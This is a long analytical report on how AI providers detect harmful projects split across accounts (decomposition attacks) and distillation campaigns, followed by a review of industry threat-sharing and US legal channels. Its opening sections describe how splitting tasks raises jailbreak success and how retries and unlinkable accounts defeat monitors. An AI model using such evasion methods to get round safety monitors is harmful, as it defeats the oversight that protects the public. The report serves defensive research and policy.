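Harmful projects split across accounts mostly can't be detected in the same way, because they generate very little traffic. The smallest extraction campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure made about 150,000 exchanges with Claude. The 91 forbidden programming tasks built for *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needed an average of four requests each. Even if all four arrived in one of the 1,500-query windows that traffic tests use, they would make up less than 0.3% of the queries in that window.

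The requests in a split harmful project don't have to resemble each other. An extraction operator sends variations on a template because a student model needs many examples of the same skill. Someone who splits a harmful task asks for several different pieces, each of which other people request for good reasons, and combines the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The evidence is in how the requests fit together, so a detector has to examine their content.

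Splitting a harmful task into pieces helps attackers. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave two harmful tasks to nine commercial models in three ways, over 1,080 runs. They counted a run as successful if the model supplied at least half of the components they had listed. The success rate was 18.7% when they put the whole task in one prompt, 26% when they spread it over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a new conversation for each piece. Splitting made little difference for some models.

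### Too little grouping, or too much

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a harmless example, a robot builder who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Suppose a provider prohibited help with building robots, and the builder used a different account for each question. If the provider judged each account separately, it would see what looked like three people asking one ordinary question each, and would not detect the robot project.

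The provider could instead group all the questions that might help someone build a robot, whoever asked them. That group would also include questions from a cyclist with a failing battery, a mechanic choosing a motor for a winch, and a student calibrating a thermometer. Together, these three have asked for everything on the robot builder's list, but they have never met and none of them is building a robot, so the provider would be wrong to block any of them.

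### Detection within one account

Early work avoided this problem by assuming that a provider could trace all of a person's requests to one account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of questions about dangerous biology. They kept the 50 questions, about 1% of the total, that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and several strong but more permissive models answered the same way. They then split these questions into fragments and tested whether a detector could distinguish those fragments from fragments of questions that the models answer freely.

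A standard safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time scored a harmful fragment above a harmless one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training the classifier on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. The researchers also kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model read them together. That model ranked harmful above harmless 71% of the time when judging single prompts and 86% of the time when judging users.

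Keeping the most suspicious prompts helped most when attackers hid harmful prompts among harmless ones. With one harmful prompt in 1,000 and a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases, precision was 13.9%, compared with 0.3% for judging each prompt separately. About six in seven flagged users were still innocent. The study's table mislabels that share as a false-positive rate, which is actually the share of innocent users that a detector flags.

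A suspicion score can also miss a piece that seems harmless without the others. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, therefore uses checklists. Experts list the components of each harmful project in advance, and a language model marks each component as present (1) or absent (0) in the assistant's answers in each conversation. Magnet then combines the marks across conversations with a logical OR, so a component stays marked as present once it has appeared.

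On a robot checklist of battery, motor and sensor, conversations marked 100, 010 and 100 would combine into 110, or two of the three components, because the second battery question doesn't raise the total. Magnet flags the user when the total reaches a chosen fraction of any checklist.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Harmful scenarios caught | Precision |
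|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Magnet's precision is calculated from its published F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and detection rate. Its three-point lead over the second detector is a difference of only a handful of scenarios. But when the researchers added 25 copies of one session's messages to a user's history, Magnet's detection rate fell only from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%. The test set was balanced between attacks and harmless histories, so precision would be much lower among ordinary customers, almost all of whom are innocent.

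Magnet can detect only projects that an expert has already broken into components, and it assumes that the operator uses only one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details or device fingerprints could link several accounts, but they did not test this.

### Detection across accounts

Liao and colleagues search separate conversations for past requests that might serve the same purpose as a new one. Ordinary search software works poorly for this because it looks for similar subjects. Given the battery question, it would return other questions about batteries and miss the one about motors. The researchers therefore trained a small search model on pairs of requests from the same project.

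For reworded requests, their model's top ten results contained 64.9% of the other pieces of the same project, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose model tested. A second model then classified each new request together with the related ones the search had found. The configuration that caught the most harmful requests detected 49.5% of them with one related request and 76.5% with five. Precision was slightly above 90% in both cases.

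Even among 50,000 unrelated real user queries, the search's top result came from the right project 95.7% of the time. That figure fell to 77.2% when the researchers added five similar requests from other projects for every test request. In the hardest test, which also added competing projects, the five search models found the right project for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests. Liao and colleagues warn that their method could block innocent users by combining unrelated queries into an apparently harmful plan, as with the cyclist and the mechanic.

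Searching the whole history for every new request would be slow at a large provider. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sorts incoming requests from all accounts into clusters of similar content. A language model reviews a cluster only when a request looks suspicious or enough evidence has built up across sessions, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

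The test used simulated cyberattacks hidden in ordinary coding and web traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75% and wrongly blocked 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, while each wrongly blocked about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Both monitors caught a smaller share of campaigns at the higher ratio, and the ratio at a large provider would probably be far higher still.

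### When the accounts cannot be linked

Sun and colleagues asked how well any such detector could work if an operator can open accounts that the provider cannot link. Their mathematical model uses assumptions that strongly favor the provider. The provider has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, and knowledge of every account link that its own data reveal. It may also know exactly what each request would contribute to each forbidden task. However, it doesn't know who ends up with the answers.

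Three questions about batteries, motors and sensors from three accounts could come from one robot builder or from three strangers, and the provider's records would be identical in both cases. Any rule based only on those records therefore cannot distinguish the builder from the strangers, however well it analyzes the questions.

The provider can still stop the builder by blocking some innocent people. It only needs to withhold one piece, so it can choose the one that the fewest innocent people request. Suppose ten innocent people ask about batteries, six about sensors and four about motor torque. Blocking every torque question stops the builder but also wrongly blocks four requests. If the provider will accept an average of only one wrongly blocked request per campaign, it can block torque questions in one campaign out of four, chosen at random, and the builder succeeds in the other 75%.

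Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better when the attacker tries each piece once and the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from innocent ones:

attacker's success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of innocent requests the provider is willing to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every forbidden task. In the robot example, D is four.

To measure D, the researchers collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same programming work that their 91 tasks required. A provider would have to block 17.5% of these requests to stop all the tasks. That share falls to about 0.8% if innocent users keep returning through accounts the provider recognises while the attacker uses new ones, because the provider can then be stricter with new accounts.

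This advantage disappears if the attacker can try again. If the provider blocks 1% of innocent requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% of the time with sixteen. Each refusal helps the attacker learn what gets through, but the provider never finds out whether the person it refused was an attacker.

Sun and colleagues also tested practical detectors, allowing each to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best detector within those limits still let the attacker complete 97.6% of tasks, and an adapted version of the clustering monitor stopped none. The original monitor had done much better in Brown and colleagues' test, but the harmless traffic there was ordinary work. In Sun and colleagues' test, the innocent users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted, and the judge was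 a small model.

A detector given perfect information about what each request provided could stop every harmful task, but it also blocked 22.3% of the innocent requests for the same pieces. When it kept a separate tally for each account, it stopped no tasks. A detector that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every task and blocked no innocent requests.

These limits may be too strict for the most dangerous subjects. If requests for the sensitive pieces made up 1% of all traffic, blocking 22.3% of them would block about 0.2% of all requests. A provider might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, although it would burden people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as security researchers. The formula also implies that a provider can stop a project with little effect on legitimate users if one essential piece has almost no innocent use. Sun and colleagues tested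 only synthetic programming tasks, so the balance in biology or chemistry could be quite different.

### Cases from threat reports

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage operation against about thirty targets in which the operators had split intrusions into requests that each looked plausible on their own. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts involved, but did not say how the operators had divided the work among them.

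The evidence that operators split projects across providers is less clear. Isak and Dressman cite threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from Gambit Security on a breach of Mexican government systems. They write that the operators used "multiple accounts, sessions, and/or model types". That wording leaves open whether any one operator split a project between different companies' models. Operators have a reason to try, because success rates in Isak and Dressman's experiments varied widely between models and between tasks.

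Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. The company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which could reveal whether an operator had also used a partner's models.

### What providers could share without the prompts

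Providers can describe some misuse without quoting anyone's prompts. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's analysis, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic wrote a summary for each of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behaviour to known attacker tactics and techniques. The most common use, seen in 67.3% of the accounts, was making tools for attacks. Another provider could use such descriptions, along with IP addresses or payment details, to look for the same operator. This should work best for hacking, fraud and influence operations, whose operators tend to reuse accounts, servers and methods.

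When users repeat a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, a provider could also describe the technique to other providers without sharing the conversations. Six testers spent two months attacking Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, and it caught many of their jailbreaks because the testers reused variants of the same ones, even after switching accounts.

Providers could share Magnet's checklists too, because these contain no user data. They could also combine the marks, so that 100 at one company and 010 at another became 110. But they would first have to know that both accounts belonged to the same operator, or they would again be combining marks from unrelated users. The marks are also sensitive, because they record that a named customer may be partway through a harmful project.

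When an operator carries out a small project once, through accounts with nothing in common, providers have almost no evidence to share. No wording repeats, and each request has an innocent explanation. Even pooling the full prompts would not show whether they came from one person building a robot or from three strangers. Providers can instead make new accounts harder to obtain, or refuse to help with the few parts of a project that hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose.

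## What has threat sharing between companies achieved in other fields?

Companies in other industries have exchanged information about attackers for more than 25 years, with mixed results. The clearest successes have come from small groups whose members investigate the information they receive. Large automated exchanges have distributed millions of records but have achieved much less.

### How banks learned to share

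In 1998 a US presidential directive introduced the information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. According to a fact sheet from NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications security, an ISAC is a private body that gathers reports of threats and intrusions, analyses them, removes sensitive details and passes the results to its industry. The first was the financial sector's FS-ISAC. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers launched it in October 1999, according to Security Boulevard's *FS-ISAC at Twenty*.

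FS-ISAC's members exchanged little information in its early years and got little of use from the government, according to the summary of a talk by its former chief executive, Bill Nelson, in IQPC's 2019 conference programme, *Agenda Day 2*. A bank that reports a break-in risks alarming its customers and showing competitors where it is weak. The summary credits the later improvement partly to anonymous submissions and the Traffic Light Protocol, which FS-ISAC's *Who we are* calls the organisation's trust model.

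Under this protocol, the sender labels each item with a colour that shows who may see it. Red restricts it to the people in that exchange. Amber lets recipients tell colleagues who need to know, green lets them tell the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. A bank can therefore warn three others about an attack without telling the whole membership. FS-ISAC also promises not to attribute data to a member without that member's permission.

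FS-ISAC's analysts process much of the information members share with each other, and brief members twice a month on regional threats. The organisation also runs standing groups for parts of the sector and a monthly meeting for heads of security at firms in certain membership tiers. Members can load indicators (signs of hostile activity) straight into their security software through FS-ISAC's automated feeds.

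Public evidence of results is mostly anecdotal. On FS-ISAC's anniversary page, an employee of a member company recalls an urgent voicemail from Nelson warning that attackers were about to flood the company's network with traffic. The warning gave staff time to start their defences. The company was on a six-month free trial and had probably contributed very little by then. FS-ISAC chose to publish this story, so it is weak evidence of how often such warnings arrive in time.

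An outside study offers some support for sector groups. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 professionals who buy threat intelligence for *A different cup of TI?*. One, at an oil and gas company, said networks of companies in the same sector quite often supplied information earlier than commercial services did.

### Automated sharing on a national scale

In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators between companies and government agencies in real time. CISA hides the sender's identity. Software checks each submission for personal information and refers possible cases to a human reviewer.

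The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, audits the service every two years. The totals in the table come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
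| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single contributors caused most of the swings in volume. Sharing collapsed in 2022 after a federal participant that had supplied about nine million indicators left. It recovered in 2024 because one security platform joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without that platform, the collection would have held about 545,000 items, hardly more than the 514,000 of the year before. The 2024 total also probably counts many of the platform's items twice, because it adds separate collections together and the platform put over four million items into each of the two largest.

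An earlier audit, covered in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of shared information even as membership grew, and Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes its finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

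By the time of the 2025 audit, CISA officials said participants were less bothered by the volume of indicators than by the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their own sector. Some participants avoided uncategorised data. CISA now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. The participants who gave the auditors feedback called AIS useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 approached. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant it had in 2024.

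A joint review by the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six departments was more favourable. It found sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law adequate, according to Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*. Under the law, these reviews examine procedures, such as whether agencies remove personal information and classify indicators correctly, and an agency can do well on these without stopping an attack.

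CISA officials reported no privacy harm from AIS in 2023 or 2024, and no complaints that personal information had been left in the shared data. But most AIS indicators describe servers and files, and a list of suspicious customer accounts would be much harder to strip of personal information.

### Why shared lists miss so much

Specialist threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators, have many of the same weaknesses. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of malicious files over nearly eight months. Among addresses listed for guessing passwords, 88% appeared in only one of the feeds covering that threat. The share was above 97% for spam, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attacks on software flaws.

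Threat feeds with little overlap can still miss most threats when combined. Li and colleagues tested the combined coverage of scanning feeds using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that has little reason to receive traffic. In three months, it recorded 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet for targets. All the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

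The feeds were also late. Most scanning feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and one took almost nine days. Nobody has a complete list of hostile addresses, so the researchers checked accuracy by counting entries that a company could not sensibly block. They found that 21 of the 47 feeds listed addresses of popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing.

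Expensive feeds overlapped just as little. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both vendors' lists, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, one was on average more than a month behind the other, although that figure comes from only 44 matches.

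The customers in the study cared less about coverage than the researchers had expected. They preferred short, well-chosen lists because their analysts' time was scarce. Eight of the 14 also said that being able to ask the vendor's analysts questions was an important part of the service, and one had a vendor's analyst assigned half-time.

For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected about six million objects that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023 in STIX, a standard machine-readable format. Over 90% of the data consisted of malware signatures and web addresses, and only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that software could use to detect an attack. About 72% of the web addresses appeared no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of antivirus scanners, but malware signatures took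 considerably longer to appear.

Opening a group to everyone does not solve the shortage of good information either. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that attracted more than 4,000 members in three months. It admitted 738 of them to its main data-sharing group, but only 47 contributed any indicators, and ten people made 90% of the contributions.

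The coalition's vetting then let only about 5% of the submitted web domains onto its public blocklist. A domain was added automatically only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had already flagged it. Volunteers were supposed to review borderline cases by hand, but they probably couldn't keep up. The researchers judged only three of 250 domains sampled from the blocklist to be legitimate, though most of the sample was already offline.

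The blocklist added most to existing defences against domains related to the pandemic, the narrow area that the coalition had set out to cover. Those defences had already acted against 58.4% of all the domains by the time they appeared on the list, but against only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. AI providers would face a similar trade-off in vetting. If they acted only on signs that several companies had already noticed, they would accuse fewer innocent customers but ignore early warnings from the first company to notice a campaign.

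### Platforms that share accounts and content

The closest existing parallel to joint detection by AI providers is Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation. Offenders often meet a child on one platform, move the conversation to another and take payment through a third. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could follow them. By the end of 2025 it had 31 members, including three financial institutions. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 shared signals that year:

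- 574,702 web addresses;
- 369,230 hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files such as images and videos;
- 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI;
- 6,941 pieces of account information.

Account information, the most useful kind for tracing an extraction campaign, made up less than 1% of the total.

Lantern requires both the sender and the recipient to check a signal. The sender may share only what is necessary. It must connect the signal to a breach of its own child-safety rules and label it with at least one term from a common list. The recipient then investigates on its own platform and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules, so there are no automatic bans. Companies also have to apply to join, sign a legal agreement, and complete annual training and reviews. One of the 26 participants could not meet the requirements in 2024 and had to leave, according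 to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

In one case, police contacted Meta about a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material. Meta investigated and shared its findings, with context, through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find a network of 18 accounts that it suspected of buying or selling the material. The payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's explanation. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts, and the wider police investigation led to multiple arrests.

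Lantern's overall results are harder to interpret. In 2025 its signals helped companies act against at least 31,504 accounts beyond those the original senders had already dealt with. That was less than a third of the 2024 figure of 102,082, even though the volume of signals grew. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition attributes year-to-year changes partly to how companies process signals and record outcomes. But it also acknowledges that some signals no longer work because offenders have changed their methods, and that companies are sharing less account information. It now encourages companies to send newer signals and several details about each offender. The headline results do not include the number of signals that pointed to innocent people.

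Lantern limits who can see its most sensitive information. When the suspected offender is a child, the Tech Coalition arranges for the sender to share the information only with the company directly concerned. In a pilot that began in 2024, financial institutions used a separate database, and technology companies sent them a signal only after confirming that the case involved money. Three participants told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received outside requests for information related to Lantern, and the Tech Coalition adopted a policy of refusing government requests whenever possible.

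The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), another industry body, focuses on content. A member that finds terrorist material can add a hash of it to a shared database, which other members can use to find matching files on their own services. Each member decides whether to remove a match. The database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Members also have a system for sharing information during attacks with an online element, which they activated seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

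These numbers measure activity, but not how much terrorist material the hashes stopped or how many lawful posts members removed by mistake. The forum has also had to work on the quality of members' contributions. In 2023 it held workshops to persuade more members to label hashes and give feedback, according to GIFCT (2024).

A company can share a hash without naming the person who posted the file. Hash matching works because people repost the same video many times. But extraction prompts vary from one request to the next, and even a small change of wording would stop an ordinary hash from matching.

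### Banks that share customers' names

Banks exchange more sensitive information, including the names and transactions of customers who may turn out to be innocent. They do so because a money launderer with accounts at three banks can keep the activity at each one from looking suspicious, much as a campaign operator does with AI providers.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, but an institution has to register with the Treasury's financial crimes bureau and check that its counterpart has registered too. It may use what it learns only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to report a transaction or keep an account open.

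Singapore's central bank opened a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. A bank can share a customer's details there only if the customer shows enough warning signs from an agreed list. It can then ask another bank for information or volunteer its own. In more serious cases, it can alert all the other banks through a watchlist after it has reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship.

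Leads from outside the financial sector can be useful to financial companies. Tori Hill, who runs Western Union's investigations of this kind, told the Tech Coalition that Lantern's leads on sexual extortion were particularly useful because the company receives very few from the police.

### Would the same methods work for rival AI developers?

A handful of AI developers could form the kind of small group in which sharing has worked best. Their security teams could know one another and call each other directly, with or without a host such as the Frontier Model Forum or a planned AI-ISAC. But anonymity would be much harder to provide than it is at FS-ISAC. If a report describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of a GPT model, readers will know that it probably came from OpenAI. Developers would need to rely more on restricting who may see a report and what they may do with it.

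Members of a small group would quickly notice if one of them never contributed. Unequal incentives are a bigger worry. Every company in Lantern wants child abuse off its platform, whereas extraction mainly hurts the developer whose model the operator is copying. The same operator may be a large paying customer of another provider, which may be reluctant to give up the revenue because of a tip.

An AI provider would also find a tip harder to check than a Lantern member does. A Lantern member can open a shared link and see whether it leads to abuse material. If an AI provider looks up a shared email address and finds an account asking ordinary programming questions, it has learned very little. It would need to know what made the sender suspicious, such as hundreds of accounts using the same prompt template, so that it could look for the same pattern in its own traffic.

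Feedback would help the sender too. In one Lantern case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, which gave those companies more confidence in their earlier decisions. An AI provider could confirm a match in the same way without sharing any conversations. If it also reported the signals that turned up no abuse, the group would learn which kinds of evidence were unreliable.

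Speed matters even more for AI providers than for users of ordinary threat feeds. Resellers replace banned accounts within hours, so a list of account details that arrives three days late may be useless. A description of the method should stay useful longer, because an operator can replace an email address more easily than a working extraction technique. OpenAI says other companies' models had the weakness that operators exploited in its July case, so even a slower warning about the technique could have helped those companies.

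AI providers may find more overlap in their data than threat feeds do. Those feeds are meant to cover an enormous number of unrelated attackers, whereas US agencies have named only six companies as the main extractors, and some resellers relay requests to several providers through the same servers. But the two commercial vendors had few indicators in common even for hacking groups they both tracked. Two AI providers dealing with the same operator might likewise find hardly any matching email addresses or payment cards, in which case they would need to compare behaviour as well.

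Legal caution may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Banks can exchange customers' names because the law specifies when they may do so and protects them from lawsuits. Lantern's members work under a detailed contract for a purpose that almost nobody disputes. AI developers would be sharing information with direct competitors about customers who may have broken only a company's terms of use.

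## What may AI developers share now, and through which channels?

US developers face little legal risk in telling each other how an extraction technique works, and the largest have a private channel for this. Sharing details about customers suspected of extraction is riskier, and sharing those customers' prompts is riskier still. Congress has not passed a law on sharing information about model extraction, so company lawyers have to apply laws it wrote to deal with hackers, email services and cartels.

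### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that its members agreed to share in March 2025:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with details such as likely culprits and technical indicators;
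- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement is voluntary and open only to members. It covers serious risks to national security and public safety, which don't obviously include copying a product to compete with it. But the second category is broad enough to include operators who use false accounts to get access.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It does not mention distillation or give figures for how much members shared or how quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about extraction attempts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis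 to Deterrence* says that, according to Bloomberg, this sharing remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June, its executive director told a House subcommittee that all six had joined the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members include the three largest US cloud companies, but not the developer of Grok, one of the models that US agencies list as extracted, or aggregators such as OpenRouter. As of February, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

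### Government channels

Intelligence agencies may know who is behind a campaign when the companies can see only accounts. On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that commits the administration to telling US AI companies about foreign extraction attempts, including the tactics and actors involved. According to Just Security, the memorandum also promises to help companies coordinate their defences. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI partly followed through by naming six companies, and they called on developers to correlate activity across providers.

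Neither document changes what companies may legally exchange. If a developer followed the advisory and a customer sued, the advisory would give the developer no immunity.

The planned AI-ISAC does not appear to exist yet. Under President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security is to create it with two other federal bodies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still going through the agencies and he knew of no timeline. He also said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

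Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because this would be faster than building new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels and so stands to benefit from that advice, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports the advice. An AI-ISAC could still admit smaller developers and aggregators, which the Forum does not. It is uncertain how much an AI-ISAC would help against extraction, because the Action Plan describes its purpose as spreading AI security information across critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals.

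At a meeting on 12 November, members of a White House AI task force discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on Reuters. They adopted no rule, and much of the discussion was about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force.

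### Competition law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals may exchange information, but they risk violating the law if the exchange helps them align prices, divide customers or agree on whom to refuse service. Courts usually judge such exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits in each case.

In 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans, and are unlikely to help companies collude.

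This reasoning applies well to a description of an extraction technique, but it may not apply to a report about customers. Suppose a provider finds 300 accounts using the same prompt template. It can tell a rival about the template and the servers behind the accounts without revealing much about its own business. If it adds that the accounts spent $2 million on a particular model last month, it also reveals something about its sales.

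Agreeing on how to respond to shared information is riskier than sharing it. If several providers promise to ban every account that any one of them reports, a banned customer could call this a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. AI providers could avoid this as Lantern's members do, by letting each company decide for itself how to respond.

According to a Just Security article, narrow sharing of information about extraction would probably survive an antitrust challenge under the rule of reason. But each exchange would need its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers would slow the sharing. The author's employer, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the DOJ and FTC for a new statement that covers distillation.

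Meserole made a similar request in June and also asked for guidance on export control law, which can restrict giving technical information to foreign nationals, including those who work for another US company. The agencies do not appear to have published guidance on distillation since then. A US statement would not change European competition law, and all the large developers do business in Europe.

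### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress turned the 2014 policy into law in 2015, and the resulting Act could settle most of these doubts if it applies to extraction. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or with the government, even where other laws would otherwise forbid it. It also protects them from liability for doing so, including under antitrust law (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

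An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control. The Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A provider that sent a rival the addresses of 300 accounts would therefore want a record of why it suspected each one.

Before sharing, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat. It could keep an email address that an operator used to open false accounts, but it would have to remove the name of a programmer who happened to buy access from the same reseller. The duty covers only what the company knows when it shares. If a reseller's account contains both people's requests and the company cannot tell them apart, it may pass on the programmer's details without breaking the rule.

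The harder problem is whether extraction is a "cybersecurity threat" at all. The Act defines this as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, integrity or confidentiality of an information system or the information on it. It excludes conduct that "solely" breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence. No court appears to have applied this definition to extraction, but some cases look much stronger than others:

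- **Stolen credentials.** An operator who uses someone else's key has gained unauthorised access to a system, so the Act very probably applies.
- **Hidden reasoning.** Operators in the July campaign against OpenAI obtained information that the company deliberately withheld. This is a good argument that they harmed its confidentiality, even if their accounts were valid.
- **False names or locations.** The operator has deceived the provider's checks, which is more than breaking the terms. But the answers are the same ones that any paying customer receives.
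- **An honest account.** A company that signs up under its own name and trains a rival model on ordinary answers has broken its contract. It is hard to identify any harm to security or confidentiality.

The last case is a little less clear under business contracts, because the exclusion refers only to consumer terms. The sharing company would still have to show that the conduct met the main definition.

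Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the Act's current definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He also said the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions related to distillation attacks.

The Act might expire before Congress acts on any of this. It lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), and later extended it to 30 September. In September, a stopgap spending law moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). As of 5 December, the Act is in force with six days left. If it lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared before the lapse,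 but not information they share afterwards.

The House has put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants Congress to add a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media.

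### Privacy law

If the 2015 Act does not cover an exchange, US providers also have to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats the contents of a communication differently from records about the customer.

A service that falls under this law may not knowingly disclose the contents of messages to anyone without consent or another exception. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so the ban may also cover a summary of one customer's prompts. One exception lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. A developer whose model is under attack can try to rely on this exception, but a rival that holds the rest of the campaign's traffic has a much weaker claim to it if its own model is not a target.

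The rules are looser for records such as email addresses, payment details and IP addresses. A provider may give these to a competitor or anyone else outside government, but giving them to a federal department requires legal process or an exception. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the wider statute also protects foreign customers of US services, so the limits still apply when an operator is in China.

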